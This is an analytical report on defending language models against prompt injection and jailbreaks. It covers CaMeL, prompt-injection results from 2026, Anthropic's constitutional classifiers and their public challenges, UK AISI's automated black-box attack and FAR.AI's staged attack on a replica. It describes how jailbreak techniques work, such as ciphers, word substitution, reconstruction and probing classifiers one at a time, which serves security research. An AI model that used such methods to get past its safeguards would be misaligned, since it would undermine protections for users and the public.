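CaMeL takes a different approach by restricting what a model can do after it reads outside text. Its designers, Debenedetti and colleagues, assume that such text may deceive the model, so the defence does not depend on recognising an attack.

The system uses two language models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, a planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps and tools needed. A quarantined model reads outside material, such as emails, but cannot use tools or change the plan. Suppose the owner asks the office assistant to find Anna's address in an email and send her the minutes. The planning model writes the steps "find the address" and "send the minutes" before either model has read the email. If the email contains a hidden instruction to delete the calendar, the instruction has no effect because the plan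 has no step that deletes anything.

The email could still supply a false address for Anna. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL deals with this risk. The program that carries out the plan labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may see it. Before each use of a tool, the program checks the labels against written rules. A rule might forbid sending a confidential file to an address taken from a stranger's email. The attacker can still change the value used in a step, but the rules limit the damage a false value can do.

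*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. Nasr and colleagues, however, say that such designs suit a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. A request such as "read my inbox and do whatever my manager asks" is difficult for CaMeL, because nobody can write the plan before reading the emails.

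Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and two similar designs out of their retest because an attack that cannot change the plan was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. This explanation is reasonable and supports CaMeL's central claim for tasks of this kind. But the researchers did not check CaMeL's good results with the same search for attacks that they used on the other defences. They recommend testing such designs on tasks where outside material has to influence the plan.

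CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* gives the example of one agent that reads a database containing a hidden instruction and passes the content to another agent that sends email. The first agent treats the content as untrusted, but the email agent receives it as part of a request from its user and so trusts it. To prevent this, the agents would have to pass the labels that mark data as untrusted along with the data.

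### Prompt-injection results in 2026

Some developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. VentureBeat compared the cards for models current in spring 2026. Anthropic gave results for four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing) and showed how attackers' success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one setting, and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

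The main outside comparison comes from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition that began in late 2025. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the reply the user sees. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

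Most of the later figures come from three other sources. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results against OpenAI's own automated attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test by Google DeepMind. The table also includes the competition result for Opus 4.5 and an earlier benchmark result for the same model, which comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

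| Model | Test | How often attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's public competition | 0.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks | 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, 63% with 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | 0.2% with one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same benchmark as Opus 5, reported by Anthropic | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
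| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.21% of queries |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind's automated attacker | 13% of scenarios within 150 queries, 34% within 320 |

Both results for Claude Opus 4.5 are valid, but they differ widely because they measure different things. The 0.5% is the success rate across every attempt by every participant, including beginners, while the 63% is a strong attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. If those tries were independent, a 4.7% chance of success on each would make that figure 99%. The 63% suggests that the model resisted some attacks almost every time and was much weaker against others.

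Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 are a large improvement on those for its previous model, Opus 4.8, which failed within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time. Gray Swan built the benchmark, so Anthropic did not choose the attacks alone. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta helped design the competition's scenarios, and Gray Swan gives developers the successful attacks on their own models. Developers can train on these attacks, so later scores on similar attacks may improve more than resistance to new ones does.

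Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing scenarios, a result The Decoder covered in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the arithmetic in the previous section, zero failures in 129 random scenarios would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. Anthropic was more cautious when it reported a browser figure of 1% for an earlier system, calling that rate a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

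OpenAI reports Astra's result as the share of queries resisted, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If each query had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker making 150 queries would have a 27% chance of getting through at least once. The real chance could be much lower if the few successes all came from the same scenarios. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in this evaluation, so the test may miss approaches that GPT-Red does not try.

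The Google DeepMind study gives the best reason to doubt that low failure rates mean the problem is nearly solved. Kurakin and colleagues note that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time when testers replay attacks from the competition. They then built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 agents that share notes and study one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make an assistant take an action unrelated to its task, such as entering health readings while it was booking a tutor.

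The result depended heavily on which model ran the attack. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked Gemini 4 Argon, Argon resisted in at least 99 of the 100 scenarios over 150 queries. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, the copy resisted in 87. That number fell to 66 when the attackers had their full 320 queries. Three models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted the full attack in one scenario.

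These rates don't measure the chance that an attacker could steal a Gemini user's data. The actions tested were harmless, and a model that would refuse to leak a password might still enter a health reading. The researchers had also switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. In a smaller test with those defences on, they used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash and succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. Twenty-five queries are too few to show how well the complete system would resist an attacker who kept trying.

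Gray Swan is now running a three-week public bug bounty on agents as companies deploy them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes it as the largest and most realistic test of its kind. Reflection has entered its model, Beam, and is co-funding the bounty with other developers.

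## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and the public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen for jailbreaks that extract information about weapons, whereas the filters in the twelve-defence retest screened for prompt injection. Anthropic announced the classifiers' results against invited attackers and a fixed list of prompts, and on the same day opened a demo that anyone could attack. Within a week, four entrants had got past the classifiers.

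### How the classifiers work

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and what they should let through. The chemical-weapons version forbids help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up restricted chemicals, but allows school chemistry, the properties of household products and lists of common medicines. The library from the earlier sections might forbid any hint of the murderer's identity but allow discussion of the detective, the setting and the author's other books.

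Sharma and colleagues used this list to generate training data. A helpful-only model wrote questions about the listed items, with both harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any refusals. The researchers then made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless questions from contractors. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for people to collect them.

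Training the classifiers on the harmless half of the list as well as the forbidden half improved their detection of attacks by more than 40%. They could separate the two kinds of content more cleanly, so they could use stricter thresholds while keeping false alarms down.

The input classifier checks everything the user sends. It should block forbidden requests. It should also block attempts to teach the model a code, because the output classifier checks only the answer and could not interpret one written in code. As the model writes each word fragment, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer when that estimate passes a threshold.

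Sharma and colleagues trained the output classifier on answers labelled harmful (*y* = 1) or harmless (*y* = 0). If *p*ₜ is its estimate after fragment *t*, training minimises

L = λ·L_text − Σₜ [*y* log *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*ₜ)]

The sum adds a penalty at every fragment where the estimate is far from the label for the whole answer. L_text, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next fragment, and it helps prevent overfitting. Over the first three quarters of training, the researchers gradually replaced *p*ₜ with the highest estimate so far. In use, a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer, so the classifier has to learn to avoid a false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer.

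When the system cuts off an answer, the user keeps the text that has already appeared. In a check on 10,000 attacks, the system blocked 96.7% when it scored complete answers, but in 117 cases (1.17%) the text a user would already have read was harmful. The headline 4.4% largely leaves out these leaks because it comes from scoring complete answers.

### Three tests, at least two systems

The table sets out what Anthropic and Sharma and colleagues report about each test.

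| | Bug bounty | Fixed prompt list | Public demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model guarded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | "A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet" |
| Classifiers | Prototype, built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Updated, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not specified |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
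| Attackers | 183 active participants | 10,000 machine-generated prompts | 339 people who passed at least one question |
| Forbidden questions | Ten | Ten | Eight |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Not reported |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate cut from 86% to 4.4% | Four passes, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

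### The bounty on the prototype

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses under set rules. Anthropic ran this one through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. It invited 405 people, nearly all chosen from about 800 applicants, and counted 183 as active because they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. The often-quoted 3,000 hours of testing is the low end of an estimate whose central value is 4,720. The researchers calibrated the estimate on self-reported hours from 69 participants, and they warn that such reports may be too high.

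The test was adaptive because Anthropic described the system's architecture to participants and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed and let them resubmit a report once. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on the number of questions answered, and paid $95,000 in total.

A language model graded each answer against a checklist of topics drawn from a helpful-only model's answers. To earn money, an answer had to score at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer. None of the 113 reports reached that score on all ten questions, but nine reached it on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

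One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more word fragments after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and they did not count it. Excluding it is fair if the claim is about the classifiers' judgement, but less fair if the claim is about the whole system, since the user receives the forbidden text whichever component failed. The researchers conclude that testers should attack the surrounding software as well as the classifiers.

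The grader also overrated some attacks. Many participants rewrote a forbidden question in vague, innocent terms, or asked for very long answers that happened to include many of the topics on the checklist. Sharma and colleagues inspected such answers and judged many much less useful than a helpful-only model's. But participants got paid as soon as they reached half the usual detail, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

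### The updated system

Few people would use a chatbot that refused 44% of ordinary requests. For the updated system, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of harmless content, reset the blocking thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. These changes produced the small average increase in refusals that Anthropic announced, but the increase was larger for some topics than others. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations from real users, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the average increase.

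The evidence that the updated system was still robust came from fixed prompts, which were synthetic attacks and a tenth of the bounty participants' prompts. On the participants' prompts, the prototype's input classifier alone had reduced the success rate from about 14% to 2%, and both classifiers together had reduced it to 0.5%. Classifiers built by the updated method did better still, with a false-alarm rate of about 1.7% on ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues caution that the result may not be representative because the participants had written their prompts to beat the prototype.

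Anthropic was less careful in places. At the start of its announcement, it claimed similar robustness only "on synthetic evaluations", but further down it wrote without this qualification that it had improved the system "to achieve a similar level of robustness". In the paper, Sharma and colleagues noted that no single technique on the fixed list had obtained answers to all ten questions, and took this to suggest that the updated classifiers also protect against universal jailbreaks.

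### The public demo

The demo ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic did not specify which classifiers the demo used, but the focus on chemical weapons matches the updated system rather than the prototype.

On the first day, a fault in the demo's interface let some users advance without jailbreaking the model, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*. Anthropic offered no prize at launch, but on 5 February it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

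Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. On 9 February, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at Anthropic, posted that one person had passed them all but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). By the end of the seventh day, four entrants had passed every level.

Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who entered as a team, used the only jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic classed Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak as borderline because he had to change it substantially for some questions and include parts of the answer in the prompt for the last one. Valen Tagliabue, who finished first, and Andres Aldana also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but they used several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the two advertised prizes and gave the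 other two entrants $25,000 between them, or $55,000 in total.

The most successful strategies included role-play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and using ciphers to hide the answer from the output classifier. The ciphers worked even though Sharma and colleagues had trained the input classifier specifically to block attempts to set up a code. Anthropic later attributed part of the weakness to checking inputs and outputs separately, and the successor system checks them together.

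Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, but these totals leave out everyone who failed the first question. In all, 13,960 people tried the demo, in more than 800,000 chats and an estimated 10,000 hours or more. Those who passed every level made up about 1.2% of the 339 participants, or 0.03% of everyone who tried the demo. Neither percentage is a good guide to how long a skilled attacker would need, because Anthropic did not report how many hours the winners spent. The 3,700 hours are the combined time of all 339 participants, so they are not comparable with the six hours that UK AISI's experts needed to break GPT-5.5.

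"Five of seven days" also slightly overstates the result, because there was no prize for the first two of those days. The first complete pass came within about four days of the prize being offered.

### Who decided, and how well

Anthropic controlled both parts of the scoring. It used its own model, Claude, to grade each answer as a pass or fail by comparison with an answer from a model without safeguards. It also decided, under its own contest guidelines, which of the four winning strategies were universal. HackerOne gives the same classification, but it was Anthropic's partner in the contest and therefore not an independent judge. Anthropic ruled against its own defence in one case, so there is little reason to suspect bad faith. The borderline case is harder to settle, since an attacker who wants eight answers may be willing to adapt a prompt between questions.

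The Claude grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic reviewed the records and found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if it had rerun the grader. Most affected users submitted again. Anthropic also regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed seven questions and failed the eighth, and the number of winners stayed at four.

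The 0.26% error rate measures only how often a second run would have changed the result, not how often the grader accepted a useless answer or rejected a dangerous one. Bounty participants had exploited this kind of weakness in grading by collecting points for related but unhelpful text. Experts in chemical weapons could have checked a sample of the demo's answers, but Anthropic's results do not mention such a review.

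### Should a partial jailbreak count?

On the day of the launch, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was disappointed by the focus on a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The bounty results give his objection some support, because more than 30 reports answered the easiest question at the half-detail bar, and the headline "no universal jailbreak" leaves them out.

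The demo's requirement of an answer to every question was also stricter than the definition used by Sharma and colleagues, who call a jailbreak universal if it works reliably on "the vast majority" of questions in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses a three-quarters threshold, so a single strategy that got answers to seven of the demo's eight questions would qualify. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, which announced a follow-up contest on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, describes a universal jailbreak more loosely still, as one that works "across many topics".

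Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a beginner making a weapon needs correct help at many stages and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which every step must succeed, and a step succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on the best bounty participant, they assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance of success per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% with full detail (0.95^50) to about two in a million (0.77^50).

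The same arithmetic supports Willison when the process is short. With five steps, the chance of success falls only from 77% to 27%, so a partial jailbreak would still help considerably. The model's steps are also assumed to be independent, though its designers acknowledge that a real person could recover from a bad answer by asking again. They present the model as an illustration, not an estimate. Whether partial jailbreaks matter therefore depends on how many difficult steps the harmful task has, and a contest that counts only complete passes cannot show whether they do. Anthropic has continued to distinguish between partial and universal jailbreaks. Willison (2026) noted in June 2026 that the company had described a jailbreak that prompted action by the US government as potentially "narrow" and "non-universal".

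### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic argued that the demo was easier to break than a live service would be, for two reasons. Entrants could see from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them and update the system.

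The point about feedback is convincing for beginners, who are Anthropic's main concern. It applies less to a trained chemist, who could judge many answers on sight. Feedback may also help explain why testers broke the demo but not the prototype, since bounty participants normally got only one round of feedback per report.

The point about frozen classifiers is reasonable but untested. The winners came from a group that averaged nearly 900 chats each, and that much activity from one account might well attract attention. An attacker could try to avoid this by spreading the work across accounts, and the demo did not show how quickly Anthropic would notice. Real attackers also have more than a week and no reason to report what they find.

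### What the demo contradicted

Within a week, a team of two had a single strategy that got the model to answer all eight of the demo's questions. This result contradicted what Sharma and colleagues had inferred from the fixed prompt list, that the updated classifiers protect against universal jailbreaks.

The public challenge also undermined Anthropic's unqualified statement that the updated system was about as robust as the prototype, but did not quite disprove it. Anthropic never opened the prototype to 13,960 people or let its attackers use a grader as freely, so the prototype might also have failed under those conditions.

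The demo did not contradict Anthropic's narrower claims. The bounty result still holds for the prototype's classifiers, apart from the programming error. The demo did not measure the share of attacks that succeed, the over-refusal rate or the amount of computation used, so it could not confirm or refute Anthropic's figures for them. Anthropic had correctly warned at the launch that its classifiers "may not prevent every universal jailbreak". It added that the remaining jailbreaks take far more effort to find when the classifiers are running. The five days without a complete pass are consistent with that, but the demo had no unguarded model for comparison.

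Anthropic later wrote in *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* that its first classifiers "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks, with one found in a bug bounty. That description is more accurate than applying the prototype's record of no universal jailbreaks to a system that refused far fewer requests.

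## Later attacks on deployed classifiers and how developers responded

In the February 2025 demo, which tested only one design, entrants broke Anthropic's constitutional classifiers within a week. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published a comparison of that design with three replacements. They had opened the earlier design to paid red-teamers again and put the replacements through similar tests. Outsiders also kept attacking these defences. UK AISI built an automated attack that got past the classifiers guarding Claude and GPT-5, and FAR.AI built a replica of this kind of defence from open-weight models and attacked it.

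### Checking the answer together with the question

In the earlier design, the output classifier had no access to the user's input, and red-teamers exploited this in two ways. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through a longer, harmless-looking text and has the model reassemble them. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer. For example, a reader might tell the library chatbot to call every character by the name of a fruit. The output classifier then receives only "the pear did it" and lets the reply through.

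Disguises like these make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, under two such attacks. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers were still worried, because the two attacks lowered accuracy by such different amounts that someone could probably find a disguise that lowers it less.

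Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. It checks the prompt first and then rechecks the conversation as the answer grows. Read alongside the instruction about fruit, "the pear did it" is plainly a spoiler. Reconstruction attacks also become easier to catch, because the model often begins its answer by putting the pieces back together. The team's existing input classifiers did this job well, so it needed no new training method. But the exchange classifier is larger than the output classifier it replaced, so the new design used about 50% more computation.

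### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Participants in the new tests tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model again graded the answers against checklists. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows their results, with computation relative to the earlier design and refusals as a share of ordinary users' traffic.

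| System | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Computation | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

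The paper reports 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt for the exchange classifier than for the earlier design, and Anthropic announced that it had cut successful attempts "by more than half". The published counts give a ratio of about 2.1. More importantly, the ratio rests on only two vulnerabilities found in 226,000 queries. At the earlier design's rate, the same number of queries would have turned up about four.

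The paper includes no significance test, so the rough calculation here is this report's own, based on the paper's counts. If the two designs were equally robust and every query were independent, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance (226 out of 921) of turning up in the exchange classifier's test. Under those assumptions, the probability that two or fewer would turn up there, a result at least as favourable to the exchange classifier as the one reported, is about 0.25.

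The real queries were not independent, because a participant who finds a trick can submit several versions of it. This makes small counts even less reliable. But all three replacements check the question and answer together, and all three did better than the earlier design. They had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in a combined 993,000 queries. With these combined figures, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.045, which is reasonable evidence that the change helped, but not that it helped by a factor of precisely 2.2.

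Other differences between the tests make the comparison harder to interpret. The earlier design guarded Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Opus 4. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because their earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight bounty questions and gave participants practice questions with the grading checklists, which should have made attacks easier to develop. They raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes.

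### How a cheap probe saves computation

The cascade and the final system save computation by using a lightweight first check to decide which conversations need a more intensive one. Because the first check passes conversations on instead of refusing them, the developer can set it to flag even slightly suspicious ones without annoying users. In the cascade, the first check was a small language model that sent about 10% of traffic to a larger one. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's safeguards also have two stages, but the first looks for sensitive subjects, such as biology, rather than signs of a jailbreak.

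In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude computes internally as it reads and writes. At each word fragment *t*, the probe estimates the probability that the conversation is harmful as

*p*ₜ = σ(*w*·*ψ*ₜ + *b*)

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of internal values, *w* and *b* are weights learned in training, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed *ψ*ₜ, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that, for a mid-sized open-weight model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per fragment, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

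Training the probe is awkward because each label covers a whole conversation, and a harmful conversation may open with a page of harmless text. If every fragment counted equally, the probe would learn to give such openings a middling score. The researchers instead averaged the probe's raw score over 16 fragments, to give z̄ₜ, and weighted the penalty at each fragment by

*a*ₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

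The constant τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. This weighting penalises the probe very little for a low score on a harmless opening, even if the conversation later turns harmful. It heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless conversation, which is appropriate because one alarm can end an answer.

On about 7,000 recorded conversations with red-teamers, the probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The final system does this for the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe passes to the classifier, weighting the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the system it announced in 2025.

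Anthropic's claim that refusals fell by 87% depends on its choice of baseline. It compares the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38% for the original classifiers. In the January paper's own comparison, the earlier design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop was about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade.

### What counted as universal

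Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. Cunningham and colleagues call the system the most robust of the four, but one vulnerability is too small a count to distinguish it from the two systems before it. At the cascade's rate, a test of 198,000 queries would find at most one vulnerability about half the time.

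Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the final system. A jailbreak counts as universal here if it gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. By the same standard, the red-teamers had found four universal jailbreaks for the earlier design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. For the cascade, the paper reports that no jailbreak met a stricter standard, which required answers to every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model gives. It does not say how many met the half-detail standard.

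According to a footnote, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper does not say whether they went on to attack the final system. Anthropic's announcement does not mention these jailbreaks. Its statement that no red-teamer "has yet discovered a universal jailbreak" applies only to the final system. A bounty that misses jailbreaks experts can find with automated tools offers weak reassurance about a system meant to stop weapons development.

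These standards differ from those of 2025. The first bounty had ten questions and no "high-risk" category, and the public demo used a different pass mark. The January paper defines a universal jailbreak in general terms as one that works consistently on a majority of questions in a domain. By that definition, the final system's single high-risk vulnerability could count as universal, because it drew answers to at least six of eight questions.

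### UK AISI's automated attack

Anthropic's bounties relied on human red-teamers, who tire and can try only a limited number of ideas. On 17 February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that does not need a person to write each new attempt. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes a search that improves the attack using only whether the classifier blocked each query. Most earlier automated attacks also needed a confidence score.

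The researchers tested the attack on the classifiers that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse. They used questions that they had not used in the search, and scored each answer by the share of specific technical details it contained.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Version attacked | 27 November 2025 | 6–7 November 2025 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
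| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 queries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Queries needed to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |

With basic follow-up prompting, the average completeness score for Claude's answers rose to 68% and the best score to 80.4%. These scores are not attack success rates. The averages leave out queries that returned no answer, so they overstate what an attacker would get from a typical query. The scores also do not show that Claude's classifiers were stronger than OpenAI's, because the researchers used different questions for each company.

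Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and said it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against its classifiers. OpenAI confirmed that this was the first automated attack it knew of to beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a jailbreak written by a person. The attack still involved some human work, because it defeats only the classifier and the researchers used a simple jailbreak found by people to get past the model's own refusals.

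It is unclear whether this attack refutes Anthropic's January paper, because the researchers may not have attacked the system described there. They tested the classifiers in place on 27 November 2025. Anthropic began its trial of the final system on Sonnet 4.5 traffic on 1 December, and neither paper says which design protected the model in November. The attack does show that a bounty for human testers may reveal little about automated attackers. Developing the attack on Claude took more than three times as many queries as the whole test of the final system.

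The $330 and $210 costs cover only the queries. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* says the method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop people with less skill and smaller budgets. The researchers also worked from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. They expect that repeated flags on a standard account would probably have led to a ban before the search finished.

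### FAR.AI's attack on a replica

Few outsiders get exempt accounts, and a company's live classifiers can change without notice. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, avoided both problems by building their own version of a layered defence. The study came from FAR.AI, with funding and some researchers from UK AISI. The team put an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. Both classifiers were copies of Google's Gemma 2, given written instructions and examples but not retrained.

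The team first tested the replica on ClearHarm, a set of questions that ask for severely harmful information and have no innocent use. Three existing attacks, including one that rephrases each question persuasively up to 40 times, succeeded on none of them. The researchers then designed a staged attack, which finds a way past each component separately and combines the results. The best of four versions succeeded on 71% of the questions within 40 attempts each. Developing the attack took 507 hours of computing on a high-end processor.

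This repeats the pattern from the twelve-defence retest. The team released its code, so others can easily check the experiment on the replica, but it is harder to say what the 71% result implies for Claude or ChatGPT.

The team favoured the defence by letting its classifiers refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could tolerate. Other differences from Anthropic's system favoured the attacker. Anthropic trains its classifiers on large amounts of purpose-made data, while the replica relied on a small general model following instructions. The replica's output classifier also checked only the complete answer, whereas Anthropic's can stop harmful text before later parts of the answer can mislead the classifier. The replica's separate input and output checks resemble Anthropic's earlier system more than the exchange classifier that replaced it.

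Tests on the replica therefore cannot establish how often an attack would succeed against the original, but they can expose a weakness that the two share. The staged attack relies on knowing which component blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's responses revealed this and that users could infer it for GPT-5. They also report finding vulnerabilities in both systems by attacking one component at a time. They recommend making all refusals look alike and running every check even after a request fails one, so that the response time does not reveal which check it failed.

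The team also developed the attack on a second replica, to which it had full access, and then used it on the first. This succeeded on 33% of questions and took only 15 hours of computing. But the researchers say this version would not work against classifiers that check an answer as the model writes it.

### Is breaking safeguards getting harder?

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the best-known figures on how the effort needed to break safeguards has changed. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

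This comparison covers only two systems, so it cannot establish a steady trend. UK AISI itself emphasises that progress has been uneven, and some very recent models still gave way to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Davies said his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some developers and about five hours for those from others. Safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable. In data from a public competition, models' scores on hard science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company puts into its defences.

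The 2026 results are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the tests covered different subjects. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which reprints a New York Times report, says that UK AISI spent about six hours getting hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, GPT-5.5. The seven-hour test a year earlier was on biology, which developers usually defend more heavily, so six hours on hacking could be an improvement even though the number is lower. The same report describes the team using thousands of automated queries to extract instructions for making anthrax from a system that the newspaper agreed not to name. The institute's blog listings up to late October 2026 include no post devoted to updating the 10-minute and seven-hour figures.

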